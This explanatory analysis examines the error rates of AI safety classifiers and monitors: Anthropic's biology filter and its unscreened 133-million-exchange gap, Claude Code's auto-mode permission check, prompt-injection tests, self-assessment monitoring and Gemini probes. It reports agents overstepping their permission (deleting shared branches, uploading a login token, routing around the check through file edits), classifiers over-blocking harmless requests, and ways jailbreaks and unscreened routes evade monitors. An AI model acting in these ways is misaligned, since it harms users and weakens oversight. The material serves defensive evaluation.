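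Some users had already complained that Anthropic's filters blocked harmless requests. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Fortune that this might happen with Fable at first and that Anthropic was working on improvements. The blogger thezvi (2026) later called the biology classifiers "draconian" in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Fable became available worldwide again at the start of July with a new classifier, which Montti (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* might cause further false positives.

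*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) explains why the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. A precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to build, and a broad one let everyone else use the model in the meantime. The broad classifier included a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless but close enough to dangerous ones that Anthropic preferred to block them. In biometric terms, the company first set the security error it would tolerate and accepted whatever inconvenience followed.

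In its August update, Anthropic narrowed the margin by rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retraining the classifier. In its tests, biology questions led to about 85% fewer switches. People who ask about lab results, symptoms or coursework should notice the difference most. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) says the change reduces blocking to curb false positives.

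The 85% reduction includes both correct and incorrect switches. Suppose the old classifier made 1,000 switches, of which 100 were correct, and the new one makes 150. If the new one still catches all 100 harmful requests, wrong switches fall from 900 to 50. If it catches only 50, wrong switches fall to 100, but half the harmful requests get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no detection rate for either version, so readers cannot tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient boundary.

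The false positive rate also depends on what the operator counts as harmless. Fable still switches models for virology, toxicology and molecular design because Anthropic considers these fields dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic would therefore count a switch as correct even when a virologist developing a vaccine would call it a false alarm. Anyone publishing a false positive rate has to state which definition of harmless they used.

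### Sending the request to another model

When a classifier wrongly flags an innocent user's request, Fable's "fallback" gives the user an answer from a somewhat weaker model instead of a refusal. Each false positive therefore does less harm, so the operator can reasonably tolerate more of them.

Let M be the cost of a miss and C the cost of a false positive. If a classifier's score is a reliable estimate p of the chance that a request is harmful, flagging is worthwhile when pM exceeds (1 − p)C, which means when

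p > C / (C + M).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the operator should flag requests with a chance of harm above about 0.1%. If a wrong fallback is only a fifth as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold drops to about 0.02%. These numbers are invented, and the real harm from a miss that contributes to a biological attack is far harder to estimate. But they show why a sensible operator might publish a higher false positive rate after switching from refusals to fallbacks.

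The saving depends on how switching works. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user changes back. If a classifier wrongly flags the third of 20 requests, the weaker model may answer that request and the 17 after it, so a flag on 5% of the requests can affect 90% of the answers. Changing back may not help, because the flagged request stays in the conversation and can trigger another switch. The classifiers also check files, search results and other material the model reads, so a user can set them off without typing anything suspicious.

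Developers who use Fable through its API get no automatic fallback unless they set it up, so for them a false positive still results in a refusal. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for requests, including false positives, that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any answer appears. It does not charge for such blocks in other categories. It explains that the three it charges for had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but the page does not list the rates.

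Users see a notice when the model changes, so they can report mistakes. At launch, according to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable instead gave degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic now lists a narrow set of these prompts among those that trigger a visible switch. Visible errors are easier to count, since a user who gets a poor answer without a notice may blame the model rather than the classifier.

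Under fallback, real attackers also get an answer, so the system is only as safe as the weaker model's answers to harmful requests. Opus has its own safeguards, and Anthropic's case rests partly on Opus's more limited abilities in biology. Flagging an attack therefore succeeds only if the second model does not give the help that the first would have given.

### 133 million unscreened exchanges

These error rates cover only traffic that the classifiers screened. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its biological weapons classifiers had not run on about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people generated these exchanges on human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a software setting meant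 for internal use switched off both blocking and logging, so the monitors that send suspicious conversations to reviewers had nothing to examine.

A fingerprint reader that fails to acquire a sample leaves the phone locked. Here, the requests passed as if the classifiers had approved them.

Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic worries about.

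After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people attacked the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both good and bad uses, but no clear misuse.

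This is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. By the rule of 3, finding no problems in 30 transcripts means that up to 10% of the group, or about 38 transcripts, could still have them. Staff read only transcripts that the model had marked, so the result also depends on the model's miss rate, which The Next Web does not give. For comparison, a filter that refused 0.05% of exchanges would have stopped about 66,500 of the 133 million. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a transcript can contain many exchanges and Sonnet 5 was looking only for high risk. Still, the difference suggests that the later search used a much stricter definition of a problem.

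Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also corrected its previous report, from February 2026, which had overlooked the feedback platforms and rated the risk as very low. It now rates the risk at that time as low, and thinks other such gaps are more likely than it had assumed. thezvi draws a similar lesson, and would think someone who claimed to have got past the classifiers was at least as likely to have found a route without them as to have found a jailbreak.

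### The detection rate of the whole system

If a share u of attacks arrives through unscreened traffic, and the classifiers detect a share D of the rest, then

system detection rate = (1 − u)D.

| Share of attacks that nobody screens | Classifier detects 95% | Classifier detects 99.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| 5% | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 76.0% | 79.8% |

As a classifier improves, a gap in screening accounts for a larger share of the system's misses. If 5% of attacks go unscreened, the classifier that detects 99.7% is responsible for only about one in twenty misses. Closing the gap would prevent nearly all of the misses, far more than improving the classifier could.

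The published figures are not enough to calculate Anthropic's actual detection rate for the period, because they give the unscreened share of traffic, while u is the unscreened share of attacks. The two shares can differ widely if attackers seek out the unscreened route. Suppose 1% of all traffic is unscreened, but attacks are ten times as common there as elsewhere. That 1% then contains about 9% of all attacks, so even if the classifier detects 99.7% of the attacks it screens, the system as a whole detects only about 91%. Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, but it found no sign that anyone had done so for this purpose.

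The May 2025 safeguards report discussed the possibility of the output classifiers temporarily failing. Anthropic thought this would be similar to, but worse than, a period when an effective jailbreak is publicly available, and expected it to be rare. It also expected public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It thought even that would give an attacker limited help, because they would need guidance over weeks or months and would keep losing access. This argument works for short interruptions, but the gap on the feedback platforms began the same month as the report and lasted eleven months without a break.

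## Claude Code's automatic permission check

Anthropic also uses a classifier to decide what its coding agent, Claude Code, may do on a user's computer. Claude Code edits files, runs commands and connects to other services, and by default it used to ask the user before doing so. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that people stop paying close attention when they are asked constantly. In "auto mode", the classifier approves or refuses these actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for most subscribers from 14 August. Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, states that newer versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan.

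A false positive blocks an action the user wanted, while a miss can allow damage that is hard to undo. In past incidents at Anthropic, one agent deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. In both cases the agent went further than the user intended while trying to help, with no attacker involved. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour.

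### Two stages of checking

Many actions skip the classifier. Claude Code automatically approves file reads and searches, which change nothing, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

In the first stage, a language model answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Actions that pass go ahead at once. If the model flags an action, it receives the same input again in a second stage and reasons before it decides. The second stage can only overturn a block, so it lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate. Anthropic gives no numerical threshold in this account, and the wording of the instruction serves as the threshold instead.

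The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions. A separate detector scans the files and web pages for injections. Without this context, the classifier may lack the information to determine what a command will affect. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't check whose job it is.

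After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. The decision returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Error rates from 10,000 actions and from 52

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions. The confidence intervals in the last column follow from the sample sizes and assume that the actions are independent of one another.

| Test set | Actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
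|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions in staff sessions | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

The false positive rate comes from about 40 errors, which satisfies the rule of 30. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine errors, too few even for the looser rule of ten. Anthropic would need about 220 overeager actions to estimate a rate of 17% to within 5 percentage points. Anthropic says the set of 52 is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can record it. The first-stage miss rate of 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over repeated runs.

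The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to decide what input the classifier should receive, so the result is probably better than it would be on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic now tells users in the documentation that an approval has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite.

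The false positive rate is more precise, but it comes from use by Anthropic's own staff. It is also unclear from the account whether the 10,000 actions include any that skip the classifier. If half of them skipped it, the rate among checked actions would be 0.8% rather than 0.4%. Even at 0.4%, a session with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block if errors are independent. Wrong blocks would be a serious nuisance if each one ended the session, but they usually require only a retry.

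Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the user would do without the check. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused about 5%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The comparison also doesn't include false positive rates.

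### The same check on vaguer requests

Outside researchers have found a much higher error rate than Anthropic's 17%. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim is clear but the limits of the permission are not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The researchers attribute the difference to the different kind of task.

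The system missed some excessive actions because agents sometimes got the same result by editing project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Its detection rate was therefore 29.7%, compared with 19.0% for the whole system. By the formula for unscreened attacks, these rates imply that about 36% of the excessive actions skipped the check.

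Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on a later version. Its classifier missed 13 of 24 excessive actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. It therefore blocked 46% of the excessive actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they repeated the decisions on the same 24 actions, the classifier missed 10 and then 16, so a single run is a poor guide to its miss rate.

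Many of these misses result from how the benchmark labels actions. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark counts deleting another person's files as excessive, but the classifier isn't given that rule. Of the 143 excessive actions by Claude Code and two competing agents, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier results. After Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the rules, Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its false positive rate from 42% to 2%. A permission check's miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the user's request specified.

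The false positive rate Anthropic reported for its own staff also did not hold in tasks without this ambiguity. In banking and messaging tasks with injected instructions, Claude Code blocked about 12% of permitted actions, 30 times that rate.

With Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, as the classifier, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but wrong blocks on the banking and messaging tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. Opus had refused all second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. Reporting only the misses would have made the change look like an improvement.

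### No successes in 720 attempts

The 17% figure covers cases where the agent itself overstepped. To test attacks by outsiders, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which prepared 72 prompt-injection scenarios and did not share them with Anthropic. A successful attack would have led the agent to do something irreversible, such as leaking private data. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, a reported success rate of 0.00%. The results for Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 were the same.

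The rule of 3 gives an upper bound on the true rate, but the bound depends on how far the ten runs of a scenario repeat one another:

| Assumption | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All runs are independent | 720 | 0.4% |
| Runs of one scenario have a correlation of 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| Runs of one scenario always agree | 72 | 4% |

Because no attack succeeded, the test provides no estimate of the correlation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the comparable mode of its coding agent Codex, let through 42 of 720 attacks (5.83%). Those could be one success in each of 42 scenarios, or five scenarios in which attacks nearly always succeeded. A breakdown by scenario could help estimate the correlation, but Anthropic published none, so 4% is the safer bound.

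Attacks could cause harm even at the lower bound of 0.4%. An attacker can plant an instruction on a web page that thousands of agents read, and every 1,000 independent readings would produce about four successful attacks.

The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

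Some readers took the result to mean much more. Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, quotes a post suggesting that Anthropic should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". The lethal trifecta is the combination, in one agent, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Willison writes that he would "love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem.

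### Attacks outside the sample

Later that month, a researcher's targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Each sample had only five runs, so the attack's true success rate is very uncertain. But if it were 4%, only about one in 1,700 such samples would have three or more successes.

This doesn't contradict either bound, because both account only for sampling error, the difference between the success rate in 720 runs and the rate in an unlimited number of runs with scenarios of the same kind. The bounds don't cover an attack that someone later designs for the system under test, because it isn't sampled from those scenarios.

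Let p be the success rate of attacks like those in the test, s the success rate of a new attack, and q the share of attempts that use the new one. Then

overall success rate = (1 − q)p + qs.

The 720 runs put a limit on p but provide no information about s, and the attacker chooses q. If p is zero and s is 60%, the overall rate is 0.6% when one attempt in 100 uses the new attack, which is above the lower of the main bounds, and 60% when every attempt uses it. Running the 72 scenarios a million times would tighten the limit on p, but s would still be unknown. Fingerprint certificates likewise provide no information about untested fakes.

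Testers can reduce the gap by looking for new attacks on the current system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of them, and Apollo then retested it on others withheld from Anthropic. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had not seen, though they came from the same testers. NIST recommends public competitions, in which many people develop new attacks, to assess systems under adversarial pressure. A competition brings in more ideas than one company has, but its results still cover only the attacks that participants found.

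### What the 0.00% supports

A fixed set of attacks is still useful for catching regressions and for comparing products and versions, because each is tested on the same scenarios. If an update raised the average success rate on the 72 scenarios to 1%, 720 independent runs would produce about seven successes, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 0.1%. Those successes would give the operator good reason to hold the update back, even without knowing how the system would perform against new attacks.

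But a test set can't measure further progress once every version scores zero on it. A harder test by the security firm Gray Swan still showed improvement, with the attack success rate after 15 attempts falling from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

The two decimal places in 0.00% suggest more precision than the test had, because a single success would have made the rate 0.14%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* handles similar figures better by explaining that they measure success in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

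An accurate statement of Anthropic's result would be: "None of 720 attacks, ten in each of 72 scenarios, succeeded against Opus 5 in Claude Code 2.1.205 with auto mode on. The attacks had been optimised against Opus 4.7. For attacks of this kind, the true success rate is probably below 4%. The test did not include attacks designed against Opus 5 or auto mode."

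## Misuse monitors that send conversations to reviewers

Claude Code's permission check has to decide before a command runs, but a misuse monitor can run after the conversation because a flag only adds the conversation to a review queue. Anthropic enforces its usage policy with automated classifiers and human review, and reviewers' time is more limited than classifier capacity. An operator can accept far more false positives from a monitor than from a filter that refuses requests, but only as many as the reviewers can read.

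### A threshold from the reviewers' capacity

Suppose a service has N conversations a day and its reviewers can read K of them. The monitor can then flag a share q = K/N of the traffic, so the threshold is the (1 − q) quantile of the scores of all conversations:

τ = Q₁₋q({s(x) : x in all conversations}).

The quantile rule for filters uses only harmless prompts, which someone has to identify. This version uses all traffic and needs no labels. But it no longer fixes the false positive rate F, which, by the formula already used for refusal rates, depends on the base rate b and the detection rate D:

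bD + (1 − b)F = q.

Ten reviewers who each read 40 conversations a day can read 400. If the service has 2,000,000 conversations a day, the flag rate is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Let harmless scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and harmful scores one with a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The results at two base rates are:

| Base rate | Harmful conversations a day | Threshold | Harmful found | Harmless flagged | Precision |
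|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 3.64 | 128 | 272 | 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 3.55 | 13 | 387 | 3% |

The thresholds are almost the same, but 400 reviews find about ten times as many harmful conversations at the higher base rate. A team twice as large, with 20 reviewers, would find about 17 more a day at the higher base rate and about one more at the lower. An operator can use figures like these to decide whether more reviewers are worth the money.

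If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the threshold would rise to about 4.85 and nearly every flag would be correct. But the reviewers would find only about 400 of the 2,000 harmful conversations. Very high precision in a review queue can therefore mean the team is too small.

The order of the queue also matters, because reviewers may not reach the end of it. A conversation with a 5% chance of involving a biological weapon should probably be reviewed before one that is almost certainly spam, so the order should reflect both the probability and the severity of the harm. AUROC is a poor measure of this order because it covers the whole ranking, while reviewers see only the top 1 in 5,000 conversations. A tester can instead count the harmful conversations among the K that the monitor ranks highest.

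### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, what priority it should have for human review and whether Claude refused it. Claude also gives a one-sentence explanation.

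The assessment takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and the intermediate results are still in memory. The extra computation is under 2%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's (Ifeng's) *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). Users do not see the assessment, and it does not become part of the later conversation.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%. For high-priority conversations, it flags 94%. Ifeng reports that in a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest model detected about 16% of violations through self-assessment and the largest detected 96%, both at a 1% false positive rate.

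At a 1% false positive rate, the invented service with 2,000,000 conversations a day would produce 20,000 wrong flags a day, 50 times what ten reviewers can read. Anthropic therefore needs the priority scores to narrow the queue. According to Ifeng, the system also groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team.

Grouping flags by account can help a great deal. Suppose the system reports every account with at least three flags in a day. If errors are independent, an innocent user with ten conversations has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being reported. At a detection rate of 78%, a user with ten harmful conversations is almost certain to be reported. But an innocent company with 10,000 conversations a day would get about 100 flags, so the system has to adjust for each account's volume. A security firm could also have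 a high share of its conversations flagged every day without doing anything wrong.

### What self-assessment found

Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Ifeng describes one investigation that found more than 100,000 serious child-abuse violations by a single API customer. Anthropic reported the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate scams that win victims' trust before taking their money. Self-assessment also flagged attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train competing models.

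These cases are good evidence that the method adds something to the existing classifiers. They are weaker evidence of its detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar operations it missed. The 100,000 violations also came from one customer, so for estimating that rate they are closer to one case than to 100,000.

O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that the same model both answers the request and judges it. A jailbreak that persuades Claude to help might also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A small separate classifier understands less of the context, but it is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model.

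Models often recognise harm in requests they answer. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a comparison of monitoring systems by the French organisation CeSIA, found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the prompts it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than 50%. Asking a model to judge a request separately can therefore catch some requests that it failed to refuse. But this does not fully answer O'Shei's objection, because an attacker can write a jailbreak to defeat the judgement as well.

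Ifeng reports that when Anthropic tested self-assessment as an immediate block, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. The attackers could learn from each block which wording to change. When the same assessment runs in the background, they get no such feedback, so they cannot easily learn to avoid it. However, the harm may already have happened by the time a reviewer reads the conversation, so this arrangement is better suited to long fraud campaigns than to a single dangerous answer.

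### Agreement with another classifier

The 78% and 94% are rates of agreement with the stronger classifier. If that classifier also labeled the harmless conversations, the 1% is an agreement rate too. Errors in its labels can make these rates look better or worse than the true ones.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are truly harmful. The reference flags 900 of these and, wrongly, 100 of the 99,000 harmless ones. It therefore flags 1,000 conversations in all, but not the right 1,000. A monitor truly detects 80% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones. Its measured rates depend on whether it makes the same mistakes as the reference:

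| | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| True rates | 80% | 1% |
| Measured, if the errors are independent | 72.1% | 1.08% |
| Measured, if the monitor repeats the reference's errors | 90% | 0.90% |

With independent errors, the monitor flags 720 of the 900 harmful conversations that the reference found and one of the reference's 100 false alarms, for a total of 721 of the 1,000 conversations that the reference labeled harmful. It also flags 80 of the 100 harmful conversations that the reference missed, and these count as false positives. In the last row, the monitor flags all 100 of the reference's false alarms and none of the harmful conversations that the reference missed. Its 800 correct flags and the 100 false alarms add up to 900 of the reference's 1,000.

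If the errors are independent, and the reference has detection rate D_R and false positive rate F_R, then

measured detection rate = (bD_R·D + (1 − b)F_R·F) / (bD_R + (1 − b)F_R).

The base rate b matters because the reference's false alarms make up more of its flags when harm is rare. If only 100 of the 100,000 conversations were harmful, the same monitor would have a measured detection rate of about 38%, although its true rate would still be 80%.

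The self-assessment monitor may share errors with its reference labels. According to Ifeng, Anthropic trained the monitor on examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded it partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. If Claude Mythos Preview also supplied the reference labels, the monitor learned to copy them, including their mistakes, and 78% would probably overstate the true detection rate.

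To correct for this, reviewers can label a random sample from each of four groups: conversations flagged by both classifiers, by only the monitor, by only the reference, and by neither. Multiplying the share of harmful conversations in each sample by the size of its group gives an estimated count of harmful conversations, and these counts can be used to estimate the true rates. The last group needs by far the largest sample, as in any search for misses.

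Classifiers often label the data in this field because people cannot read enough conversations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a test of probes, takes its labels from a language model judge and leaves unlabelled passages out of the evaluation. If the unlabelled passages tend to be the ambiguous ones, the measured error rates will be too low.

### Two-stage monitors

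Anthropic runs self-assessment on every conversation because it takes little compute. An operator whose classifier needs more compute usually screens conversations with a lighter classifier first and escalates only the ones it flags, as Anthropic does with its blocking classifiers.

Let the first stage pass on a share D₁ of harmful conversations and F₁ of harmless ones. Of those it receives, the second stage flags shares D₂ and F₂. Then

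combined detection rate = D₁D₂ and combined false positive rate = F₁F₂.

These formulas do not require the stages to be independent, but the tester has to measure D₂ and F₂ on conversations that the first stage passes on. Harmless conversations in that group look suspicious, so F₂ is usually higher there than on ordinary traffic.

Since D₂ cannot exceed 100%, the combined detection rate cannot exceed D₁. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and a second stage with D₂ = 95% and F₂ = 2%. For simplicity, let these rates stay the same at both first-stage thresholds:

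| First threshold | D₁ | F₁ | Conversations passed on | Combined detection | Combined false positives | Detection with a perfect second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 1% | 10,089 | 85.5% | 0.02% | 90% |
| Lenient | 99% | 10% | 100,089 | 94.1% | 0.2% | 99% |

With the strict threshold, ten harmful conversations never reach the second stage, so improving that stage can't catch them. The lenient threshold sends nine of them through, but the expensive second-stage classifier then has to process ten times as many conversations. The operator therefore has to choose the first threshold based on the detection rate the whole system needs, then check that its budget covers the second stage.

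Anthropic encountered this limit when it searched for incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first selected about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. A fourth was in a transcript that the selection had left out, even though Claude had internet access in it. Anthropic then ran an inexpensive scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude reviewed without finding any other incidents of similar severity. The search could still have missed incidents in transcripts that the scan didn't flag.

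OpenAI's biology monitor for o3 and o4-mini, introduced in April 2025, reasons about each prompt and can make the model refuse to answer. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's latest AI models have a new safeguard to prevent biorisks* reports a success rate of 98.7% in tests. If a topic classifier that used less compute ran first and sent the monitor only 90% of the dangerous prompts, the combined success rate could be 88.8%.

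The 98.7% figure also does not account for users who try again after a block, which is one reason OpenAI still relies on human monitoring. If each new prompt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 50 prompts would have a 48% chance of at least one success. A human reviewer who saw dozens of blocked prompts from one account could close the account before the attacker reached 50.

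### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes run on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Checking a prompt with a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to classify it. Google DeepMind has since deployed such probes.

They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. Since the validation data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, the threshold in effect minimised

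10 × false positive rate + miss rate.

This may look as if the researchers considered false alarms worse than missed attacks. But they weighted rates, and harmless prompts are far more common than attacks. With C for the cost of a false positive and M for the cost of a miss, the average cost per prompt is

(1 − b)C × false positive rate + bM × miss rate.

The two expressions have the same minimum when (1 − b)C = 10bM. If the base rate b is 1 attack in 10,000 prompts, these weights make a miss (M) about 1,000 times as bad as a false positive (C), but at 1 in 1,000 they make it only about 100 times as bad. An operator who copies the weights without knowing the base rate therefore can't tell what trade-off they imply.

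With the threshold fixed, Kramár and colleagues tested the probe they selected on several kinds of prompts that differed from the validation data. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier:

| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts, flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
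| Harmless security conversations, flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside long prompts, missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither classifier is better on every set, and the probe's miss rate ranges from 2.4% to 42.5% across them at a single threshold. The paper also ranks the classifiers by their weighted average error on these sets, which is 2.0% for Flash and 2.6% for the probe. Those averages fit a weight of 2 for misses rather than the stated 5, which would give about 3.1% and 4.2%. The separate rates are a more reliable guide than the averages.

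Simpler probes performed worst on long prompts. One that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of attacks inside long prompts, because a short harmful request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Using only the highest-scoring tokens finds the request, but it gives a long harmless prompt many chances to trigger a false alarm, and one such probe flagged 82.1% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe avoided both failures by using the highest average score over any ten neighbouring tokens.

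Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with a language model, using two thresholds. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and the language model decides the rest. Let U be the share of attacks above the upper threshold and B the share between the two. If the language model detects a share D₂ of those between, then

combined detection rate = U + B·D₂.

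The same formula gives the false positive rate if U, B and D₂ are replaced by the corresponding shares of harmless prompts. Suppose the probe puts 50% of attacks above the upper threshold, 40% between the two and 10% below the lower one, and the language model detects 85% of those it checks. The system then detects 84% of attacks. With a perfect language model it would detect 90%, because the other 10% fall below the lower threshold. The upper threshold similarly limits how low the false positive rate can go, because the language model never checks the harmless prompts above it.

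In the tests, a system that sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The margins of error were wide, so the evidence is stronger for the cost saving than for the gain in accuracy. These methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

### Disagreement over what counts as misuse

Kramár and colleagues had security experts label many of their prompts, but they still suspect that wrong labels account for some of the errors. Biometric testers largely avoid this problem because, apart from clerical mistakes, they know whether two fingerprints come from the same finger. Whether a conversation is misuse, however, depends on a policy and on someone's reading of it.

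Many hard cases come from biology and security. Constantin points out that developing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to stop. OpenAI argues in its GPT-5 system card that a yes-or-no choice about refusing works poorly for such subjects, because a general answer may be safe when a detailed one would help an attacker. It therefore trains the model to keep its answers safe rather than to classify the user's intent. A monitor with a review queue still has to flag some conversations and not others.

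An operator can measure the disagreement by having two reviewers label the same conversations without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they label 1,000:

| | Reviewer B: harmful | Reviewer B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: harmful | 40 | 20 |
| Reviewer A: harmless | 30 | 910 |

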